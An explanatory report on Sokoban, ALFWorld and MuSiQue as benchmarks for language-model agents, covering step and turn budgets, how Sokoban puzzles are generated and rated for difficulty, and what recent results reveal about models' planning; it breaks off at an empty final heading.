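# Sokoban, ALFWorld and MuSiQue as tests of language-model agents: what they measure and how step budgets set their difficulty

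## What are these three tests, and what counts as a step?

Sokoban, ALFWorld and MuSiQue test how well a language model carries out a task that takes several actions rather than a single reply. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, and MuSiQue is a collection of questions that each chain together two to four simpler ones. Hiroyuki Imabayashi wrote Sokoban as a hobby in Japan in 1981. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built *ALFWorld* as a text version of ALFRED, a dataset of instructions for a simulated household robot, so that an agent could learn the chores in words, with less computation, before attempting them in the simulator. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue* as a harder test of reading comprehension, with the evidence supplied alongside the question. Nobody designed any of the three for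 today's language-model agents, so each research group decides for itself how to turn them into agent tasks, including how long an agent may keep trying.

### The agent loop

In this report, an agent is a language model running in a loop. A program sends the model a description of the current situation, called an observation. The model writes its reasoning and names an action. The program carries out the action in the environment (the puzzle, the kitchen or the document collection) and sends back the result as the next observation. The loop repeats until the agent finishes the task, fails it or reaches a limit.

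The form now in common use comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At time t, the model receives an observation o_t and chooses an action a_t based on the context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), which is everything it has seen and done so far. The model can also write "thoughts" between actions. A thought is added to the context and can affect later choices, but it doesn't change the environment or get a response from it.

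A transcript in *State-OPD* (2026) shows the loop in ALFWorld. The task is to put a clean mug in the coffee machine. The first observation lists the kitchen's cabinets, drawers, countertops and appliances, but not their contents. The agent goes to cabinet 1 and finds a vase. It goes to cabinet 2, opens it, and finds a sponge and another vase. It continues along the row to cabinet 6, which holds a cup and a mug, and picks up the mug with its tenth command. It still has to wash the mug at the sink and carry it to the coffee machine.

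An *episode* is one attempt at one task, from the starting state to success, failure or the limit. A *trajectory* is the full record of an episode. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a series of triples (o_t, z_t, a_t), which hold the observation, the model's reasoning and the action at each step. Some researchers, including Hartmann and Koller (2024) in *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents*, keep only the observations and actions. That is enough to tell whether an agent failed, but often not enough to tell why.

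A *step* is one action in the environment: one move in Sokoban, one household command in ALFWorld, or one search in MuSiQue. A *turn* is one call to the model. Each turn in the mug transcript is also one step, because each call produces one command, but turns and steps differ in many Sokoban experiments.

The *budget*, B, is the most an agent may use in an episode. Researchers count it in steps, turns, tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), money or time. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the agent gets at most T turns and a checking program then scores the trajectory. The *success rate* is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task within the budget, so readers need to know the budget to interpret it. Budgets vary even within the same test. In ALFWorld, *ReSkill*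 (2026) allows 50 steps, while the prompt in *LifeMem* (2026) allows 20.

The *optimal solution length*, L*, is the smallest number of steps that completes the task. In the mug task, someone who knew where the mug was would need three commands to get it (go to cabinet 6, open it, take the mug) and four more to finish (go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine, put it there). L* is therefore at most seven, and lower if another mug was in plain view. The agent had already used ten steps by the time it held the mug, and most of the extra steps came from not knowing where to look.

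This is called *partial observability*: the agent sees only part of the state and must explore to find the rest. L* doesn't account for this, since the shortest solution assumes full knowledge from the start. A sensible agent in an unfamiliar kitchen will usually need more than L* steps, so the gap is a poor measure of its competence. L* also doesn't specify the route. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, point out that two good Sokoban solutions may push the boxes in different orders. L* is still useful. According to Hartmann and Koller, it is the objective indicator of difficulty that researchers discuss most often, and experiments on other agent tasks have found that it affects performance.

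### The three tasks

In Sokoban the player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it, provided the square beyond is free. The player cannot pull a box, or push two at once. The goal is to get every box onto a target. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) prints a very small puzzle, in which `#` is a wall, `P` the player, `X` a box, `O` a target and `_` empty floor:

```
######
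###P_#
###X_#
###__#
###O_#
######
```

Two moves down solve it, so L* is 2. Suppose instead that the player walks around the box (right, down, down, left) and pushes it up. The box is now in a corner, with walls above it and to its left. To move it out, the player would have to stand where one of those walls is. This is a *deadlock*, a position from which no sequence of moves solves the puzzle. The whole grid is visible from the start, so the agent could foresee the deadlock. Sokoban requires the agent to look ahead. On small grids a program can find L* by breadth-first search, which examines every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on until it reaches a solved one. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) uses this method on rooms six or seven squares across with two or three boxes.

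A typical ALFWorld task is to put a clean mug on a shelf. The agent has to find a mug, take it, wash it, carry it to the shelf and put it down. A single command, such as "go to" or "clean", stands for a series of small robot movements. After each command the agent reads a short sentence about the result and what is at its current location. If the command fails, the reply is only "Nothing happens", without a reason. The agent can undo most mistakes, for example by putting a wrong object back down or closing a cabinet. Slicing can't be undone, but Shridhar and colleagues left out ALFRED's slicing tasks. A planning program keeps the complete state as a list of facts, such as that the mug is in the microwave and the microwave is closed. A planner can use this list to look for a shortest solution, but the agent can't see it.

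MuSiQue contains the question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Answering it takes three facts: Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Each single-fact question inside the larger one is a *hop*. In the original test the model receives 20 paragraphs, some relevant and the rest distractors, and answers without taking any steps. To turn this into an agent task, later researchers replaced the paragraphs with a search tool. In *ReSkill* the agent can search or submit an answer, and it has at most four turns. If every hop takes one search, a three-hop question uses all four turns, three to search and one to answer. A four-hop question fits only if one search turns up two of the facts or the model can supply one without searching. Because of these exceptions, the number of hops is only a rough guide to L*.

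| | Sokoban | ALFWorld | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | The whole grid | Its present location and the effect of its last command | 20 paragraphs in the original; with a search tool, only the passages its searches return |
| Can it undo a mistake? | Often not: one bad push can cause a deadlock | Nearly always, at the cost of more steps | A poor search wastes budget and spoils nothing; a submitted answer is final |
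| One step | One move | One household command | One search; the original has no steps |
| Can a program compute the shortest solution? | Yes, on small grids | In principle, from the hidden full state | Not exactly |
| What counts as success | Every box is on a target | The objects are in the state and place the task names | The answer matches a reference answer, exactly or by word overlap |

The bottom row reflects Hartmann and Koller's distinction between tasks whose goal is a state of the world and tasks whose goal is an answer. A Sokoban program can check the grid after every move and end the episode when the last box is in place. A MuSiQue agent has to judge for itself when it knows enough to answer, and it can stop too early.

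### Why ten steps and ten turns are different limits

The prompt for the small puzzle above gives the agent ten actions and lets it put several in one reply. In the printed example, the model misreads the grid, placing the target directly above the player although it is at the bottom, and replies with "right" and "up". The first move takes the player away from the box, and the second runs into the wall and changes nothing. Failed actions still count as steps in this set-up, so the agent has used one turn and two steps, and the counter drops from ten to eight. If the limit had been ten turns, the agent would have nine left, enough for many more than eight moves.

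Other Sokoban experiments allow different numbers of moves per turn. *CAST* (2026) accepts one, and an illegal move uses up the turn, so the number of steps equals the number of turns. The prompt in *VAGEN* (2025) allows up to three, so ten turns could hold thirty steps. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles that need at least five moves, and allows three moves per turn and three turns. Its separate limit of 100 steps has no effect, because the turn limit stops the agent after nine. An agent that made one move per turn, to see the result before choosing the next, would run out of turns after three moves and could not solve any of these puzzles.

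Bundling moves also has a drawback, because the agent gets no observation until the whole bundle is finished. This need not hurt in Sokoban, where the rules fully determine what each move will do. But in an unfamiliar ALFWorld kitchen, an agent that sent "open cabinet 2" and "take mug 1 from cabinet 2" together would be guessing what the cabinet contains.

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on Sokoban with different limits on the number of actions per turn, and ended evaluation episodes after five turns. The success rate rose from 12.11% with one action per turn to 33.59% with six, then fell to 22.27% with seven. The paper attributes the rise to more room for planning and the fall to noise from very long action sequences. Part of the rise, however, comes from the larger total number of moves, since an agent limited to one move per turn for five turns cannot solve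 a puzzle that needs six moves. It is unclear how much of the rise this explains, because the paper's general set-up also capped training episodes at ten actions. If that cap applied in these runs, two actions per turn were already enough to reach it, and the rise from 16.41% at two to 33.59% at six must have come from something other than a larger total.

Sources define "step" and "turn" differently, which makes such comparisons harder. RAGEN's documentation page *Sokoban Environment* calls each model call a "step", though each call contains three moves. In *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025), a turn lasts until the model gives its final answer to a human user, and may include several model calls, each of which counts as a step. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* numbers steps and limits turns, treating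 the two as the same, which works only if every turn contains a single action. Yao and colleagues class a thought as a kind of action, but this report does not count it as a step because it has no effect on the environment.

A thought does use tokens, however, and some budgets are set in tokens. Lin and colleagues cap a Sokoban episode at 2,500 tokens. An agent that reasons at length before its first push can use up that budget with hardly any moves made, and the episode counts as a failure.

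## How is a Sokoban puzzle generated, and what makes one harder than another?

In Sokoban the player moves up, down, left or right and can push one box at a time but cannot pull. A board has as many targets as boxes, and any box can go on any target. The player can also push a box off a target. A move into a wall, or into a box with no free square behind it, changes nothing.

RAGEN's documentation prints this board, where `P` is again the player, `X` a box and `O` a target:

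```
######
#__P_#
#_XO_#
###__#
######
######
```

The box has to move one square to the right, so the player must first get to its left. Left, left, down, right solves the puzzle with three moves of walking and one push. Suppose the player goes down and then left instead. The first move puts the player on the target, and the second pushes the box the wrong way:

```
######
#____#
#XPO_#
###__#
######
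######
```

The box is now in a corner, with walls to its left and below it, so two moves have produced a deadlock.

A box in a corner is harmless if the corner is a target. Deadlocks can also occur away from corners. Two boxes side by side against a wall permanently block each other. A single box against an unbroken wall can slide along it but never leave it, so the puzzle becomes unsolvable if that wall has no target for the box.

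### Finding the shortest solution

Breadth-first search can prove that the board above needs four moves. A position here consists of the player's square and the squares of all the boxes. From the start, one move leads to three new positions, with the player to the left, to the right or below. A second move adds four more, one of which is the deadlock. A third adds another four, two of which are still deadlocked. On the fourth move, the search reaches a position with the box on the target. It has already covered every position reachable within three moves, so no shorter solution exists and L* is 4. The agent in RAGEN's printed record took six moves, two of which ran into an obstacle and changed nothing.

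This method is practical only while the number of positions is small. A board with n floor squares and b boxes has at most C(n, b) × (n − b) positions, where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose squares for the boxes and n − b is the number left for the player. A 6×6 board has 16 squares inside its outer wall, so with one box it has at most 240 positions. An 8×8 board with two boxes has at most 21,420, which an ordinary computer can go through in well under a second. A 10×10 board with four boxes has at most about 38 million.

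L* counts moves, because each move is a step for the agent. Some researchers count pushes instead. Jarušek and Pelánek (2010), in *Human Problem Solving*, describe a position by where the boxes are and which area the player can reach without pushing anything. All the walking between pushes then drops out, and the search gets much smaller. But the two counts can favour different solutions, as on this board:

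```
#######
###___#
#POX__#
#_###_#
#_____#
#######
```

In Sokoban, sometimes no single solution minimises both pushes and moves. Suppose a box must move one square left, but the player is standing to its left. The player can walk round through the lower passage and push the box once, which takes ten moves. The player can also push the box one square right, walk round it along the top, and push it back two squares, which takes three pushes but only eight moves. An agent's step budget counts walking as well as pushing, so the relevant minimum is eight moves.

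### What PSPACE-completeness does and does not imply

Papers often call Sokoban PSPACE-complete, which can make a model's failures look excusable. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input and no limit on time. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be efficiently translated into it. A fast general method for Sokoban would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

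Culberson, in *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (1997), proved the result by building puzzles that imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The parts are small arrangements of walls and boxes. One lets the player through in only one direction, because going back would strand a box. Another is open or closed, and the player can reopen it only from a separate entrance, so a set of these can record the symbol on a stretch of tape. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the machine halts with the answer "yes". If the machine starts with n symbols on its tape and takes t(n) steps, the number of moves in that solution grows in proportion to n + t(n). A machine with a tape of limited length can still run for a number of steps exponential in n, so even the shortest solutions to some puzzles are exponentially long.

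Each longer tape needs a larger board, and the theorem is about what happens as boards grow without limit, so it can't show how hard a board of any one size is. An 8×8 board with two boxes has only 21,420 possible positions, and the theorem can't explain why a language model fails there. Culberson's puzzles also differ from ordinary ones. In a solution to one of his, no box ever goes more than one or two pushes from its target, whereas ordinary puzzles require the player to push boxes some way across a room.

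### Making a puzzle by playing backwards

A program that scattered walls, boxes and targets at random would often produce puzzles with no solution. The usual generator avoids this by starting from the solved position. It comes from Racanière, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who needed millions of different puzzles to train a neural network. Schrader's *gym-sokoban* (2018) is an open-source version that later researchers have built on. The generator works in three stages:

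1. It carves a room. The program begins with a solid block of wall and moves a digging point through it at random, clearing the square it is on and some of the squares around it. At each step the point has a 0.35 chance of picking a new direction, low enough to favour longer corridors. By default it takes 1.5 × (width + height) steps, or 30 for a 10×10 board. It never clears the outer wall, so a "6×6" board has at most a 4×4 interior.
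2. It puts the targets and the player on randomly chosen floor squares.
3. It places a box on every target and plays the game in reverse, with a player who can walk and pull but not push. A depth-first search, which follows one line of play as far as it can before backing up to try another, explores the positions this player can reach. The program gives each position a score and keeps the best one as the start of the puzzle.

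The last stage guarantees a solution because every pull is a push run backwards. If the player steps left and drags a box one square left, stepping right pushes it back. Making the generator's moves in reverse order and in opposite directions therefore returns every box to its target.

The score in the third stage is

RoomScore = BoxSwaps × (sum of the distances between the boxes and their original targets).

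BoxSwaps is the number of times the player stopped pulling one box and started pulling another, and the distances count squares horizontally and vertically, ignoring walls. If a box or the player is standing on a target, the score is zero. The score is meant to favour puzzles in which the boxes have far to go and the player must keep switching between them. Racanière and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee a complex puzzle, but they found that it gave a good mix of easy and hard ones. The formula needs an adjustment for one-box boards because, as written, it scores them all zero, since there is no second box to switch to. If a program counts the first pull as a switch, the score is the distance from the box to its target.

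Grid size, the number of boxes and search depth affect the resulting puzzle most. A larger grid allows longer routes, but it can also give the player more room to get round a box. An extra box multiplies the number of positions and adds another possible obstacle. Search depth is the maximum number of reverse moves the search can make in a row, 300 by default in the original generator. The program picks the best-scoring position it finds at any depth up to that limit.

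Even the depth at which the program found a position is only an upper bound on L*. Suppose that, on RAGEN's board, the generator had placed the player in the bottom right corner of the room, with the box on its target. The player walks round to the left of the box in five moves, pulls it one square left on the sixth, and walks to the starting square in three more. The generator has reached this board at depth 9, but L* is 4, because whoever solves the puzzle can stop once the box is on the target and need not retrace the first five moves. Depth-first search can also inflate the depth, because it keeps the first route it finds to a position, which may not be the shortest. A search depth of 30 therefore means that no puzzle needs more than 30 moves, and many may need far fewer.

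The guarantee that each puzzle has a solution also assumes no limit on steps. Racanière and colleagues stopped each attempt after 120 steps, but their generator could in principle produce a solvable puzzle that needed more.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, deal with the problem by measuring solution length after they generate each puzzle. They scramble their Sokoban boards with reverse pulls, add walls at random, and run a solver to find the optimal solution. They keep only the puzzles whose optimal length falls within a chosen range. For their other puzzle, which involves sliding numbered tiles around a square, they check that the shortest solution is exactly the length they specified.

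### Why length is not the whole of difficulty

Knowing L* exactly would still leave open how hard a puzzle is. Here is a corridor with L* = 12:

```
################
#PX___________O#
################
```

The player pushes right twelve times. No other push is possible, and there is no way to cause a deadlock. A solver could lose count, but could hardly choose wrongly. This next board has L* = 8:

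```
######
#__O_#
#PXXO#
#____#
######
```

The player is standing right behind the boxes, in line with a target, but cannot push two boxes at once, so one has to leave the row first. In the shortest solution, the player pushes the left-hand box up, pushes the other one right onto its target, and then comes back to push the first box along the top: down, right, up, right, left, left, up, right. Four pushes are available at the start, since the player can push either box up or down. Both downward pushes make the puzzle unsolvable, because they leave a box against the bottom wall, where there is no target. Only the shorter puzzle requires the solver to see how moving one box affects the other.

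The best evidence on what makes one puzzle harder than another comes from human solvers. Jarušek and Pelánek put 35 puzzles on a website and recorded every move that visitors made. Almost 300 people solved at least one, spending 785 hours in total. Each puzzle had four boxes, and the mazes were similar in size and layout, yet the median solving time ranged from one minute to almost an hour. In *Difficulty Rating of Sokoban Puzzle*, Jarušek and Pelánek tested which properties of a puzzle predicted these times. The table gives two correlations for each property. Pearson's measures how closely the property and the solving time follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures only how closely their orderings of the puzzles match. A value of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

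| Property of the puzzle | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Number of positions | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Length of the shortest solution, in pushes | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Pushes in that solution that take a box further from the targets | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Fewest switches from one box to another | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Fewest switches between two pairs of boxes | 0.63 | 0.82 |

The number of positions did not predict difficulty, and length predicted it only weakly. The measure in the last row was the best at ordering the puzzles by difficulty. A program computes it by dividing the four boxes into two pairs, finding the solution that switches between the pairs least often, and repeating this for every possible division. A low number of switches means that the puzzle splits into two smaller ones that a person can solve almost separately. The median time was 3 minutes 2 seconds for a puzzle that needed only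 two switches, and 53 minutes 49 seconds for one that needed at least seven.

The fourth row offers some support for the generator's score, which also counts switches between boxes. The support is indirect because the generator counts switches in its own wandering route, while Jarušek and Pelánek counted them in the best solution. They also measured length in pushes, so the study doesn't show how well L* in moves would have done. With only 35 puzzles, small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between length and the pair measure is wide.

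Jarušek and Pelánek also simulated a crude solver. It never enters a deadlock, and at each turn it picks an available push at random, with extra weight on those that bring it closer to the solution. The average number of pushes it needed had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with human times, the highest of all the measures, although they had tuned the extra weight on the same 35 puzzles. Unlike L*, this measure reflects how many plausible wrong turns lie beside the right path. Their later paper, *What Determines Difficulty of Transport Puzzles?*, covered more than 100 puzzles of several kinds. Again, neither the number of positions nor the length of the solution explained the large differences in difficulty.

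Some of this should carry over to language models, but the exact numbers may not. People see the board as a picture, while a language model usually reads it as lines of text and can mistake where something is. Such mistakes could make a wide board or a long corridor harder for a model than we would expect from human solving times. Li and colleagues similarly caution that a tile puzzle with a longer optimal solution takes more actions but is not necessarily harder for every solver.

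Visitors could also restart a puzzle. On average, 73.8% of the positions in these puzzles were deadlocked, but visitors spent only 14.5% of their time in deadlocked positions because they soon noticed and restarted. They made 21,511 attempts and solved a puzzle 2,071 times, or roughly once in ten attempts. A language-model agent usually gets one attempt per episode, so it fails if it reaches a deadlock. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, since it gives its agent up to three attempts at the same board, along with the agent's notes from earlier attempts.

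### The boards that researchers use now

The most common way to make Sokoban harder for an agent is to add boxes. Jiang and colleagues do this, and so does *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), which trains a model on two-box puzzles and tests it on four-box ones. More boxes tend to mean longer solutions and more ways to get stuck, but the number of boxes controls difficulty only roughly. All the puzzles in the human study had four boxes, and some took people about fifty times as long as others. The rest of the set-up also varies between research groups.

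| Source | Boards | What controls the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| RAGEN's printed examples | 6×6, one box | Board size and number of boxes; the two examples have L* of 4 and 2 |
| *Travel Back To Move Forward* | 6 or 7 squares across, two or three boxes | Board size and number of boxes, with L* known from breadth-first search |
| Lin and colleagues | 8×8, two boxes | A search depth of 30 |
| *gym-sokoban* | 7×7 to 13×13, two to five boxes | A choice of ready-made sizes |
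| Li and colleagues | Made by their own generator | Number of boxes, then a range of optimal lengths |

Li and colleagues wrote their own generator because they could find no standard Sokoban benchmark that produces random puzzles of a chosen difficulty. Until there is one, success rates on 6×6 boards with one box and 8×8 boards with two can't be compared directly, and the model with the higher rate may not be the better one. Even two sets of 8×8 puzzles with two boxes may need solutions of quite different lengths if one was generated with a search depth of 30 and the other with 300. Rule changes also affect comparisons. *gym-sokoban* includes a version in which the player can pull boxes, which removes the irreversible moves, and another in which each box has to go to the target of its own colour.

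A fixed set of boards would remove most of these differences. For *MageBench*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2024) generated 182 levels of varying difficulty and stored them so that anyone can test a new model on the same puzzles. Their results are still hard to compare with the others because they report points instead of a success rate. Their scoring system, adapted from *gym-sokoban*, gives 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing, and subtracts 0.1 for every step. An agent's score on a level is the highest total it reached during that level. It can therefore earn points for placing one box even if it then deadlocks the other, while a success rate would count that episode as a failure.

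## What do language models' Sokoban results show about planning?

In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models only on corridors where the player has to push one box in a straight line. The models began to fail once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, they suggested that the cause was "inherent architectural limitations", but results from newer models, some of them on much harder puzzles, do not support that conclusion. A model can fail at Sokoban because it misreads the board, loses count, forgets where things are or picks a bad push, and only the last of these is a failure of planning in the usual sense.

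### The corridor test

Each SokoBench puzzle is a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the target at the other and the box in between. The corridors are 5 to 100 squares long, in steps of 5, and each appears in four rotations, which makes 80 puzzles. A solution takes about as many moves as the corridor has squares, all in the same direction. The model receives the rules, one solved example and the puzzle as text, then has to write the whole solution in one reply, without feedback. Its reasoning and answer together may use at most 32,768 tokens.

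Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B, all from 2025. Each model tried every puzzle eight times, and an answer counted only if it matched the shortest solution exactly. All three did best on short corridors, got worse quickly at intermediate lengths and failed almost completely on long ones, although the drop came at a different length for each model. GPT-5-mini's accuracy also had an odd peak on corridors of about 50 squares, which they tentatively attributed to memorisation.

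They present accuracy as curves, but they give figures for how many more tokens each model used as the corridor grew:

| Model | Extra tokens per extra square, correct answers | Extra tokens per extra square, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 51.1 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.8 | 55.2 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 39.4 | 85.9 |

The fits are loose, especially for wrong answers, but they help answer the objection that the models simply ran out of tokens. At DeepSeek R1's rate for correct answers, 100 squares add about 5,100 tokens, far below the cap. The models did often reach the cap on long corridors, but Monti and colleagues read the reasoning and found that this was mainly because the models kept repeating the same move or thought. A higher cap would probably have produced longer loops. A tight cap would matter more, because at the same rate, the 2,500 tokens that Lin and colleagues allow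 for an entire Sokoban episode would cover only about 50 squares.

### Planning or counting?

Monti and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model of errors. Suppose that a language model miscounts with probability p at each move, and that one slip ruins the answer. The chance of solving a corridor of length ℓ is then (1 − p)^ℓ. With p = 0.02, it falls like this:

| Moves | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
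|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 82% | 60% | 36% | 13% |

A model that gets each move right 98% of the time would still fail most 50-move corridors. To solve 90% of the 100-move corridors, it would need an error rate of about 0.1% per move.

The formula fits the results only roughly. It predicts the steepest fall at the start, but the measured curves stay fairly high for a while before dropping. It also can't produce a peak at 50. A slip rate that rises with length would fit better. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect one: as irrelevant text builds up in a model's context, the chance of a wrong prediction increases with each planning step.

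This explanation doesn't involve planning, because a corridor gives the model no choices to make. Counting matters even more because SokoBench treats a single extra move as a failure. In an ordinary Sokoban program, a model could solve every corridor by writing the right direction 100 times, because once the box is on the target at the far end, further pushes run into the wall and change nothing.

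Monti and colleagues also found answers that would leave the player standing on the target. They took these as evidence that the models had lost track of the rules, since the box should be in the way. But they calculated the player's final position ignoring obstacles, so an answer with exactly one move too many would also put the player on the target. These cases may therefore be counting errors as well. Monti and colleagues conclude that counting is the main source of error, and they describe the corridors as mainly a sanity check.

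DeepSeek R1's results on other Sokoban puzzles suggest that its corridor scores don't reflect a general inability to plan. In *Dyna-Mind*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave it ordinary one-box puzzles on 6×6 boards, where a careless push can cause a deadlock, and it solved 96.6% of them. It chose one move at a time and saw the new board after each. The prompt also listed the coordinates of the player, box and target, so the model had little to count. The puzzles were also shorter than the long corridors, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered most.

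### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers had already argued about the same issue, using the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves.

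Critics replied that the models had to write out every move and were hitting output limits. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which several models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, wrote a short program to solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though the full solution has 32,767 moves. The *Comment* also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of the puzzle's difficulty, because each move follows from a simple rule.

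Shojaee and colleagues answered that the failures came well within the context limits. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 required moves, and with ten disks it came within about the first 100 of 1,023. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) supports this. No answer in its Tower of Hanoi tests was cut short with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and it concludes that tokens were not the main limit.

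This is good evidence against the simplest version of the output-limit objection, but it doesn't establish a limit on reasoning. A model that slips on 2% of moves makes its first error at around move 50 on average, however long the whole solution is, and would succeed with seven disks about 8% of the time. Small, independent slips would therefore produce roughly this pattern of early errors and a collapse at seven or eight disks. The test with the program shows that the models knew the method, which is a standard programming exercise, but not that they could carry it out by hand without mistakes.

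Another explanation was that a model predicts that it can't finish within the output limit and gives up early. To test the effect of output limits, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that each reply could be short. SokoBench offers some evidence that models don't give up, at least in corridors. Its models used more tokens as the corridors got longer, and none declined the task early.

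### Newer models and long plans

The strongest evidence against a fixed limit near 25 moves comes from 4×4 sliding puzzles, in which the player rearranges numbered tiles by moving them into a gap. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) tested seven models on puzzles whose shortest solutions ranged from 10 to 60 moves. As in SokoBench, the model had to write the whole solution in one reply, without tools or feedback. In tests published in October 2026, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved every puzzle on all three attempts.

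Their solutions were often much longer than necessary. On the puzzles that needed 50 or 60 moves, Astra used 71 extra moves on average, so a typical solution had about 126 legal moves. A language model can evidently write a correct plan several times longer than 25 moves in a single pass. Weaker models did worse. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.5% of puzzles with shortest solutions of 10 to 40 moves, and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 56.0%. Most of their failed plans were legal sequences that ended in the wrong position.

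Scoring makes a large difference here too. Astra's score on the 10-to-40-move puzzles was perfect, but it would have been 26.7% if only the shortest solutions had counted. Sliding puzzles are also more forgiving than Sokoban because the player can undo any move. Cheng and Ling chose boards on which the shortest solution never moves a tile further from its place, and left Sokoban for future work.

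Monti and colleagues have since softened their claim. The abstract of the journal version no longer mentions architectural limits and instead attributes the decline to errors that build up and can't be corrected when a model writes its answer in a single pass. This explanation fits the evidence better, and it implies that a model should do better if it can see the board again while solving the puzzle.

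### Writing the whole plan or acting turn by turn

In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with real Sokoban puzzles and recent models. Their 225 puzzles use boards from 6×6 to 10×10 with one to three boxes. For each puzzle, a solver found a solution with the fewest pushes. These solutions had 2 to 67 moves, with a median of 19, and the model could make up to three times as many moves as the solver's solution. In one version, the model wrote the whole plan at once. In the other, it made up to three moves per turn and then saw the new board. Both versions had the same limit on total moves.

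| Model, reading the board as text | Whole plan at once | Up to three moves per turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 66.2% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model | 8.9% | 32.4% |

GPT-6.1 gained 19 points from seeing the board again, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained only 4. A separate test suggests that GPT-6.1 gained more because it makes more errors in tracking the player's position. Zhang and colleagues gave the models a board and a list of 5 to 20 moves and asked where the player would end up. Gemini was almost always right, while GPT-6.1 was right about 87% of the time, equivalent to an error on roughly 1% of moves. Seeing the board again every few moves stops these errors from building up.

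With that problem mostly gone, the two models had nearly the same success rate, and their remaining failures seemed to come from poor planning. Across both models and both the text and image versions of the boards, 131 of the 140 failed turn-by-turn episodes ended in a deadlock. The models could read the board and apply the movement rules, but they still made pushes that left the puzzle unsolvable. SokoBench's corridors can't test for this kind of mistake.

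Zhang and colleagues also gave the models mazes with no boxes, where every move can be undone. GPT-6.1 solved 96.4% of the mazes and Gemini solved all of them when acting turn by turn from text. The mazes also had shorter solutions, of at most 17 moves, so irreversible pushes may not explain the whole difference from Sokoban.

The smaller open models failed for more basic reasons. Given a text board and a single move, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct correctly said whether the player would walk, push or be blocked only 28.7% of the time, not much better than guessing. When Zhang and colleagues removed the board and told it what was in the two squares ahead, it was right 98.3% of the time. It could apply the rules but couldn't find the relevant squares on the grid, so a low Sokoban score for a model like this is almost no evidence about its ability to plan.

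### Does it help to know what each move will do?

Yu and colleagues tried to separate predicting the result of a move from choosing a good one, using puzzles with one box on a 6×6 board. The model first proposed a plan. A program then carried out the plan, recorded the resulting positions, and reset the puzzle. The model saw these positions and could revise its answer before making its actual move.

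| Model | Without the true next positions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.9% | 71.1% |

All three are earlier models, and each gained only three or four points. GPT-4o gained 13.5 points from the same help in ALFWorld, which, unlike Sokoban, hides part of the state. The information also covered only the plan the model had proposed. It could show that a push led to a deadlock, but the model still had to think of a better push.

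Exploring alternatives helped much more. In another set-up, Yu and colleagues had a model try up to 16 continuations of up to five moves each in the real puzzle. A second model estimated how promising each one was, and DeepSeek V3 combined the results into a decision. This system solved 96.4% of the puzzles, while DeepSeek V3 alone solved 57.0%. However, it had two advantages over an ordinary agent. Yu and colleagues had trained two of its parts on Sokoban, and it could undo a disastrous push.

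### Models trained on Sokoban

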